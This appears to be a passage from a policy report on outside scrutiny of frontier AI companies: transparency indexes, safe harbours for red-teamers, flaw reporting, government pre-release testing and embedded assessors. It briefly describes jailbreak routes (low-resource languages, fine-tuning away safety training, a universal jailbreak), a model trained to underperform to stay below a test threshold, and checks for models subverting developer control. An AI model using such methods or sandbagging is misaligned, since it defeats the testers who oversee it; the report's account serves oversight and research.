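Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The report also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had created a durable replacement. Readers can check whether the pledges were weakened or dropped by comparing old and new versions of the companies' frameworks.

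Experts can judge the quality of a safety plan, which a count of disclosures doesn't measure. But the Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or an even split between As and Fs. Companies also get credit on some indicators for cooperating with the Institute or sharing a political position. One indicator is whether the company answered the Institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

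| Company | Transparency Index, 2024 (out of 100) | Transparency Index, 2025 (out of 100) | White House commitments, to end of 2024 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | 53% | Not graded |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | 80% | C+ |
| Google | 47 | 41 | 77% | C |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | 83% | C |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | 67% | D+ |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | Did not sign | F |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 | Did not sign | F |

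### What a high score means

IBM scores far higher than OpenAI on transparency but far lower on the White House commitments. It earned many of its transparency points by disclosing how it built its model, including the cost, which it put at $10 million for one small model in its Granite family. Those facts are useful to customers and researchers but are little help in judging catastrophic risk. OpenAI builds much more capable models, so its silence on a safety question matters more than IBM's would. None of the three scores ranks companies by how dangerous their models are.

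A point for disclosure means only that the company has published a statement on the subject, whether or not the statement is true. A company that publishes its safety test results earns the point even if the model did badly. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. Its grades also draw on public safety tests that outsiders run on the models, but it regards these tests as only a partial measure of harm.

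The scores are more useful for showing where companies publish nothing. A legislator drafting a disclosure law can see from the Index that almost no developer describes its training data properly, and that competition has not fixed this. But researchers can only score public information, and Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour confidential disclosure. For example, university researchers cannot score California's confidential reports on internal use.

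### Testing models under the company's rules

Anyone with an account can test a model to some extent, and outsiders have found serious faults. They got past safeguards by writing in languages with little training data, and used companies' own fine-tuning services to remove a model's safety training without being noticed. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) collects many such examples and explains why researchers hesitate to look for more.

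The main obstacle for university researchers is the terms of service that every user accepts. In 2024 leading companies' terms prohibited tests of most sensitive flaws. Goldman, in *Experts call for legal ‘safe harbor’*, names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney among them. The ban was understandable, because a researcher who asks for weapon instructions to see whether the model refuses looks just like someone who wants the weapon. Companies had already suspended some researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

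A researcher who loses an account may have to abandon other projects that depend on it. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers therefore choose milder tests, wait for someone else to go first, or share their results only with friends. They base this on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues rather than a survey, and nobody can count the studies that researchers never began.

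Even with the company's approval, an ordinary account shows only part of the system. If a chatbot refuses a request, the refusal may come from the model, a separate filter or the website's software. To find out which safeguard worked, a researcher needs to test them separately. Researchers may also need the probabilities behind the model's answers, a version without safety training, and a copy that the company won't change during the study.

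Some companies run researcher access programmes, which offer free use or deeper access to selected applicants. In 2024 applicants complained that companies put few staff on these programmes, left some applications unanswered and seemed to favour people with contacts inside the company. By 2025, five of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index (Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and Writer) disclosed that they gave outside researchers free credits for their models. Only Amazon and IBM disclosed how many outsiders had special access.

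### Protecting researchers who test without permission

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies offer researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, a company agrees not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under the technical one, it agrees not to suspend their accounts for doing the research.

The technical promise is harder to keep, because an attacker can also claim to be a researcher. The proposal suggests two ways to handle this. Companies could let universities or trusted non-profits decide who gets a protected account, or they could decide themselves and give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Outside approval would stop companies from denying accounts to their critics, but a capable researcher without a university post might struggle to get one. Any suspended researcher could appeal, but only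 after the company had already interrupted their work.

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection for third-party researchers when the safe harbor proposal appeared. AI as Normal Technology's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, written by the proposal's authors, reports that OpenAI read an early draft and responded by extending its existing legal protection to academic research on model safety.

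In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for people who report security flaws, published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise for other companies to adopt. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith research from any of its terms that would get in the way, and agrees not to sue or report the researcher. The promise covers only the company's own systems and only research that people report to the company while the scheme is running. Many companies have adopted HackerOne's similar 2022 statement for ordinary security research (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

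A company can give up only its own right to sue. CyberScoop describes a US Justice Department policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law, but research into whether a model is biased or gives dangerous advice may not count as security research. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that copyright law probably still prohibits researchers from breaking digital locks for such research. No company's promise can remove that risk, so the full protection researchers want would require a change in the law.

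### Telling the right people about a flaw

A researcher who finds a fault then has to work out whom to tell. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from companies, universities and security organisations. The shortest form had seven fields and the longest had 53. Only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know these systems existed, or which one to use.

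The problem is worst for flaws that affect several companies, such as a prompt that defeats the safeguards on many models. Organisations that receive a report don't normally pass it on, so the researcher has to fill in a separate form for each company, and any company they leave out may stay exposed.

FLARE-AI is meant to fix this with a single form. The researcher first classifies the problem and then sees only the relevant questions, of which as few as six are compulsory. The system turns the answers into a standard report, which the researcher can download or send to several developers, security organisations and incident databases at once. The form is a compromise between researchers, who wanted it short, and companies, which needed details such as the exact model version and whether the user had reached the model through a website or another product.

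OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to develop the system, which makes it more likely that reports will reach someone who can act on them. But the company still decides whether to fix the flaw. A dated report that also went to an outside body would make it hard for the company to claim later that it hadn't known about the flaw.

### Meta's 2020 election studies

To show how a product changes its users' beliefs, researchers need data about those users and a way to change what some of them see. Testing the product from outside is not enough. Meta allowed both on Facebook and Instagram in a collaboration with academics during the 2020 US election. Academics would need a similar agreement with a chatbot's developer to run similar experiments on its users.

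The academics took no money from Meta. Joshua Tucker, a New York University professor who co-chaired the group, told the journalist Kurt Wagner (2020) that this was crucial to their independence. After initial meetings with the company, the team chose to study polarisation, political participation, knowledge and false beliefs, and trust in democratic institutions. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*, the team registered plans for more than a dozen studies in advance, which made it harder to change the research questions after seeing the results. Meta employees co-authored the papers.

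Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the work throughout so he could comment on it publicly. He and several of the researchers told Columbia Journalism Review that Meta had provided nearly all the data the academics requested and hadn't tried to influence the research.

The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023, two years later than planned. In some experiments, the team changed how users' feeds worked or removed reshared posts. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) quotes Michael Wagner's summary that these changes didn't reduce polarisation and removing reshared posts left people knowing less about politics.

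In an article published in *Science* alongside the papers, he called the studies rigorous and trustworthy but argued that they should not be a model for future collaborations. He wrote that the academics had "independence by permission from Meta", a phrase quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. The project had needed the company's approval, and the company could refuse the next one.

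One of his examples, reported in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, concerns timing. He said Meta's researchers expected the experiments on users' feeds to show no big effects and pushed to finish those papers first. He suggested this could be read as an attempt to make the first headlines reassuring, so that new regulation would seem unnecessary. The order in which papers appear can mislead the public even if every paper is sound.

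The academics defended the project mainly by pointing to what they had learned from the data. Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023) reports that they thought it had shown the huge value of such access, although people involved also warned against repeating the arrangement. The agreement protected the papers from interference but left Meta free to interpret them publicly. Nick Clegg, a senior Meta executive, wrote that the experiments added to evidence that key features of Meta's platforms don't by themselves cause harmful polarisation. Tech Policy Press's *The Politics of Social Media Research* reports that the academics who had done the work disagreed with the company's interpretation.

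The political scientist Kevin Munger argues in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* that the platforms change too quickly for anyone to repeat the experiments. Better terms could not have solved this problem, and a study of an AI model would face it too.

### A legal right to data

The European Union has tried to make some research less dependent on companies' goodwill. Under Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, researchers can apply to a national regulator for access to internal data from online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must use the data to study the systemic risks a service creates in the EU, or how well the company reduces them. They must also belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose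 who funds them, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge.

If the regulator approves the application, it orders the company to provide the data. The company can object that it doesn't have the data, or that releasing it would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides. Detailed rules for these requests have applied since October 2025. Under this system, Meta could have objected to requests for particular data, but it could not have refused to take part.

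Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is of limited use for checking frontier AI. It covers an AI developer only if that company runs a large enough platform or search engine, and it was written to give researchers data about those services, not access to a model's weights or training records. Researchers also may not know what to request, because outsiders may not know what data a company keeps. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 give universities no comparable right to examine models.

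### Credits, partnerships and jobs

Researchers who take no salary from a company may still depend on it. Those who need free credits or early access for their next project have a reason not to offend the company that supplies them. The company can put pressure on them without asking for a favourable result, because it can decline to renew the arrangement. It may also fund the research even when it doesn't pay the researchers. The academics in the election studies were unpaid, but Meta funded one of the resulting papers in *Science*, according to Information for Practice.

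People also move between universities and the companies they study. Kevin Klyman, a lead author on the 2025 Transparency Index, took a job at Google in October 2025, two months before the Index appeared. Wan and colleagues say the team had finalised the scores by then, that he did no further work on the project, and that a colleague reviewed his contributions. The Stanford centre that runs the Index has partnerships with Google and with IBM, which received the highest score in the Index's history. The team says these links didn't affect the results. It publishes the companies' reports, so a sceptic can rescore IBM from the same evidence.

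The field is also small. Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, another leader of the Index, also co-authored the White House study, the safe harbour proposal and FLARE-AI. Bommasani helped write the EU's code of practice, whose signatories score about 11 points higher on the Index than other companies. These four works share authors, so their agreement that companies disclose too little is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent teams.

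Conflicts of interest matter less when other people can repeat the work. Anyone can dispute a score based on public documents, but outsiders can't rerun an experiment done on Facebook's users in the autumn of 2020. They have to trust the academics, Meta and the one observer Meta allowed to watch.

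## Government testing of models before release

Governments can obtain models that companies rarely give university researchers, such as unreleased models or copies with the safeguards removed. In the United States and Britain, AI companies provide these voluntarily. China requires companies to pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public. The main American tester is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small office in the Commerce Department that was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026.

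### How the American agreements work

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in August 2024. The agreements gave the government access to each company's major new models before and after release. CAISI later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

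NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes how a company gives CAISI early access to a model, often including a version with reduced safeguards or none. Testers use that version to measure what information the model can provide. They also test the version the company plans to release, to check whether its safeguards work.

Specialists from other agencies can join the tests, and they give CAISI regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, where officials can use secrets that most private assessors may not see. In *‘It feels like early COVID’*, Gold reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told CNN it is hard for anyone outside government to measure whether a model knows classified information and might leak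 it.

CAISI shares what it finds with the company, which decides what to change. The agreements are meant to encourage "voluntary product improvements", and also keep officials informed about what the newest models can do. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that neither the companies nor the rest of the federal government is legally required to listen to CAISI.

### More than 40 evaluations, few public results

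CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models that companies had still not released. The total seems to include tests done after release. Only a few of the evaluations have public reports, such as those the American and British institutes published together in late 2024 on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The first agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

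CNN's sources told Gold that CAISI deleted the announcement of the May agreements within days because the White House thought it would conflict with a planned executive order. In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out that order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. CAISI could continue testing and sharing results inside the government. In November, the Associated Press reported that CAISI had not resumed publishing.

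The number of evaluations measures how active CAISI is, but not how many tests found a danger or how many companies made changes afterwards. If a company describes a government test in its transparency report, readers can't compare that description with CAISI's own findings.

### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create two things.

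The first was a classified set of tests for hacking ability, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying and code-breaking agency, decides which models exceed the threshold. A model that is poor at hacking but gives expert help with biological weapons could therefore fall below it.

The second was a voluntary framework for companies that want to work with the government. They can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will receive it early. The government gets access for up to 30 days before the model's release to those partners, not before its public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company could offer two days and still comply with the order. An earlier draft reportedly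 proposed 90 days.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It suggests bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. The agencies would still make the final decision.

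### A finished framework that nobody has published

The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. Staff went through it three days later with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who attended those meetings or heard about them.

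Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models, whose weights the company does not release, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the government would store the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and keep detailed logs of access. Officials from several agencies would take part.

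The White House has refused to publish the framework. In September it agreed to settle a public-records lawsuit by the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, but around the end of October it declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The executive order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the government does not have to broadcast a document just because it is unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

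Defenders of the secrecy cite national security and say the document will keep changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepts that the government may need to classify the tests, but he told The Daily Signal there is "no good reason to hide how the program works" (*SCOOP*, 2026). His distinction is sensible because a company that knew the test questions could train its model to do well on them, or to do badly and stay below the threshold. Publishing the deadlines, the appeal process and the rules for choosing trusted partners would not carry that risk. It would also help companies that weren't invited to the August meetings and have to plan their releases without knowing the rules.

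The framework also left out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Testing before release matters most for these models because a developer can't recall them afterwards. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include them. Even if it does, a voluntary American scheme would have little hold over Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source said that the scheme relies on companies that want to be in the US government's "good graces", and that China doesn't care about that.

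### Whether it amounts to licensing

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and on Fable 5, the version meant for the public. The controls effectively took both models off the market until Anthropic had worked with the government to strengthen their security. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and said it had done so at the government's request. It released the model more widely on 9 July, a day after Axios reported that the administration had approved the launch.

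*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so it had good reason to agree to a "voluntary" request. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects subtler pressure. If most companies join a voluntary scheme, it can become the expected standard of care, and a company that stays out may damage its reputation.

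Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues by contrast that the order creates no licence, and that the president could not lawfully create one without an existing statute or a new act of Congress. It argues that courts would quickly stop any attempt. The export controls may also have been open to legal challenge. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog describes export law as a strained basis for restricting a model, partly because the administration had rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list.

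Each side is partly right. The order's disclaimer covers only the section it appears in, and the Commerce Department acted under other powers. A company that refused to cooperate might win in court, but it could lose months of sales while it waited. But the critics' two main examples predate August, so they show how far the government was prepared to go but not how the finished framework operates.

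A proper licensing system would at least include published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the action against Anthropic was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold, and that it apparently followed a report from Amazon about a way to bypass the model's safeguards. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days earlier, but the results had little influence on the decision.

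### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain set up its institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests models and does research but has no regulatory powers. Like CAISI, it depends on companies to cooperate.

Companies have given the UK institute a great deal of access. When Anthropic restricted an early version of Mythos mainly to American organisations, it made an exception for the institute. At the time, the agency that protects the US government's civilian networks reportedly had no access, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

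The institute also publishes some of its results. In April 2026 it rated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. The model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. In December the institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which included results from a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2.

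The companies' safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that CAISI found, according to Transformer. This may mean the British testers are better at finding flaws or have more time to look. It may also mean CAISI's findings were classified or the companies chose not to mention them.

### China's compulsory assessment

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. A company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, as most public chatbots could.

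In China, the company first tests its own model. The country's cybersecurity standards committee issued instructions in February 2024 calling for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. At least 90% of the answers in a sample had to be acceptable, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer. The company submits its results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which can test the model itself before the national office decides.

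The regulator can therefore keep a chatbot off the market, a power that neither CAISI nor the UK institute has. But the tests concentrate on content. The 31 risks include undermining socialist values, discrimination and violations of privacy or copyright, and a model that is very good at hacking could still pass. The measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. The regulator publishes the names of the services it has registered but not their test results.

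### Choices for a new testing scheme

| | CAISI agreements | Framework under Executive Order 14409 | UK AI Security Institute | China's filing system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory for most public chatbots |
| Main concern | National security | Hacking ability | Security and safety, including hacking and safeguards | Content |
| What the public can read | A few older reports | The executive order, but not the framework, tests or threshold | Some results | Names of registered services |
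| Power to stop a release | None | None under the order | None | Yes |

A voluntary scheme is quick to start and easy to change, and companies may be more candid with testers who can't punish them. But a voluntary scheme can miss the companies whose models most need testing. The Congressional Research Service warns that major developers may decline to take part in the American framework. A compulsory scheme closes this gap within a country's borders but needs a law that defines which models it covers.

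Giving a tester the power to block a release makes its findings harder to ignore, but it also gives politicians a reason to interfere. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued in May that companies should share models with CAISI voluntarily, because any compulsory checkpoint would become a political tool. The following month, the government showed that it could stop a release without a formal one. Several bills in Congress would give a regulator explicit power to block models. The Center for American Progress wants any such power to be temporary, with public disclosure of each decision and a right to challenge it in court.

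### Too little time and too few people

Government testers can run out of time to check a developer's fixes, as happened with GPT-5.5. Experts at the UK institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak that got past the model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own tests confirmed this, but the institute was unable to verify that the final safeguards worked, so the public had only the company's word that they did.

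A testing agreement can guard against this by setting aside days for a second test after the company makes its changes. In August, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. Testing a near-final version makes the results more likely to apply to the released model, but leaves less time to fix any problems the testers find.

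CAISI has about 30 staff to deal with five of the country's largest AI developers and with foreign models. Its regular budget is $10 million a year, but Transformer puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, including part of a two-year loan from another government fund. The UK institute has more than three times as many staff and roughly six to eight times as much money, depending on whether the comparison includes the loan. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a US House bill, would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and write its duties into law.

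Some officials would prefer that the NSA do the testing. Others told CNN that only CAISI has the right staff and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work. A company might then learn that its model had failed a test but not be allowed to know why.

### Political direction

The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as head of CAISI four days after he started in April 2026. Transformer reports that this was partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Morris reports in *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months and that the director of CAISI's parent agency took over temporarily.

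In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

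Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or play down CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that a closer relationship with the president could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. The UK institute's links with the rest of government seem to have increased its influence, which lends some support to the second view. Its chief technology officer, for example, also advises the prime minister on AI.

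The UK institute still publishes its methods and results, so outside experts can notice when a conclusion doesn't match the evidence. CAISI has stopped publishing its own, and outsiders would have no way to tell whether someone had changed a finding.

### When the government is also a customer and an opponent

A government that tests a company's models may also want to buy them or restrict what the company does. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over a purchase. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon insisted on using them for "any lawful purpose". Early in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems.

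The government argues that Anthropic's ability to influence its models after selling them is a security risk, because the military could come to depend on them. Anthropic argues that the government was punishing it for its position. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

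The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the department that designated Anthropic a security risk also decides which Anthropic models the framework covers. A company in that position might reasonably worry that frank conversations with testers could be used as evidence against it. The dispute does not seem to have ended cooperation. Anthropic kept working with the White House during the court case, and the NSA was reportedly using Mythos in April despite the designation.

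A second conflict emerged in early December 2026, when The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted them to limit further work to a small team coordinating with it. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

The case for a pause is that nobody can take back a method of breaking encryption once it has spread, and that banks, hospitals and armies need time to replace the affected systems. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the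 age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that researchers should disclose such findings carefully but not slow down, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

The NSA protects American communications and also breaks into foreign ones, so it could benefit from a weakness that nobody else knows about. Companies can't tell from a request for secrecy which purpose it serves. Executive Order 14409 allows conditions on how the government uses the models it receives. A company could use these conditions to bar officials who get a model for testing from also using it for intelligence work, and to require them to report any flaw they find in widely used software to the people who can fix it.

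## Agreeing terms with an independent assessor

A private assessor has no power to demand anything from an AI company. It can see and publish only what the company has agreed to, so the contract between them largely determines what the public will learn.

Until 2026, contracts with independent assessors often covered tests of a single model shortly before its release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such tests and includes extracts from the contracts. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let assessors work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire,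 a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

| Clause | OpenAI's external testing, 2025 | METR at Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI's pilots, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Outside tests, reviews of OpenAI's methods, trials by subject experts | Risks from Anthropic's models and safety practices | A set topic for each assessor |
| Access | Models intended for release, and more where a test needed it | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, records and staff |
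| Time | Mostly before a release | Ongoing; one assessment took 11 weeks | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
| Payment | Offered to every assessor | No money, but free use of models | No money for METR or Transluce |
| Publication | Only with OpenAI's approval | METR decides | Assessors decide, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Redaction | Confidential information, including results from unreleased models | Non-public information | Confidential information |
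| Disagreement | OpenAI has the final word on publication | METR can say whether redactions affected its findings | Transluce can appeal to executives and a board committee |

### What the assessment is for

The Frontier Model Forum, an association set up by AI companies, distinguishes several purposes for outside assessment, including confirming the developer's work and testing a model independently. An assessor confirming the developer's work mainly needs its records and methods, while one testing independently needs the model and the freedom to choose the tests.

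OpenAI has asked outsiders both to run their own tests and to review tests it ran itself. For GPT-5, outside teams ran their own tests of hacking, deception and the ability to work alone for long periods. For gpt-oss, an open model, OpenAI tested whether an attacker could retrain it to be dangerous in biology or hacking. Few outsiders had the equipment to run that experiment, so OpenAI ran it and had outside reviewers assess its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the experiment in response, listed the recommendations it had adopted and explained why it rejected the others. OpenAI has also asked biologists to try their own scenarios on models that never refuse a request, which adds expertise that standard tests may lack.

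Reviewing the developer's work costs less than running new tests, but it limits the assessor to the questions the developer chose. Independent testers may find a problem the developer never looked for, but because they have less time and computing power, they may also miss one the developer would have found.

An assessor's work is an audit only if it checks the company against a stated standard. METR said in 2024 that it had not claimed to audit anyone. It had done its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements and without the access needed for a proper evaluation, yet some people believed that it oversaw all the leading companies and would raise the alarm. A contract can prevent this misunderstanding by stating the purpose of the work and barring the company from calling a limited review an audit.

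### Scope and access

A narrow scope is easier to finish and gives readers a clear question and answer. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the four claims that Apollo Research will examine at OpenAI:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
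- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

A company that chooses the questions can also steer an assessor away from problems. One compromise is for the company to choose the area and the assessor to choose what to look for. For example, METR's first assessment at OpenAI will cover the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and METR will set its own priorities within that run.

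The argument for much broader access is that some dangers appear long before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to meeting this need. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave the six staff equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks, although Anthropic, unlike a bank, can choose to send them away.

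OpenAI's pilots offer less access. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks the pilots may satisfy the accord but do not fulfil the promise OpenAI's chief executive made in September.

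Rules on which staff an assessor may speak to matter because staff can point out problems that nobody wrote down. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo Research may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. This helps OpenAI keep secrets, but it could also deter an employee who wants to report a problem without a manager knowing. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

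Transluce negotiated a useful protection in case OpenAI refuses it access. It can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. A cooperative company loses little by agreeing to this term.

The company may also want a say in who does the assessment. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who works inside the company, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Those are reasonable grounds for rejecting someone, but a company could use them to exclude its sharpest critics. An assessor could ask for the right to disclose how many people the company rejected and on which grounds.

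### Time

An assessor, like a government tester, can examine an early version of a model, a near-final one or both. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it gave outside testers early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for release. An assessor that stays on throughout training can cover both stages, but this costs much more.

The length of a visit is not very informative without the number of people. METR's assessment at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That comes to about 28 weeks of one person's work. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says it plans to put six people inside OpenAI for four months. That would be around 100 weeks of one person's work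 if all six are full-time.

A fixed period stops an assessment from dragging on until its findings are out of date, but it also lets a company use up the time by handing over data slowly. Starting the period only once the promised access works would remove that incentive. Transluce's six weeks will not be enough for a full assessment, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a more complete one in early 2027.

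### Who pays the assessor

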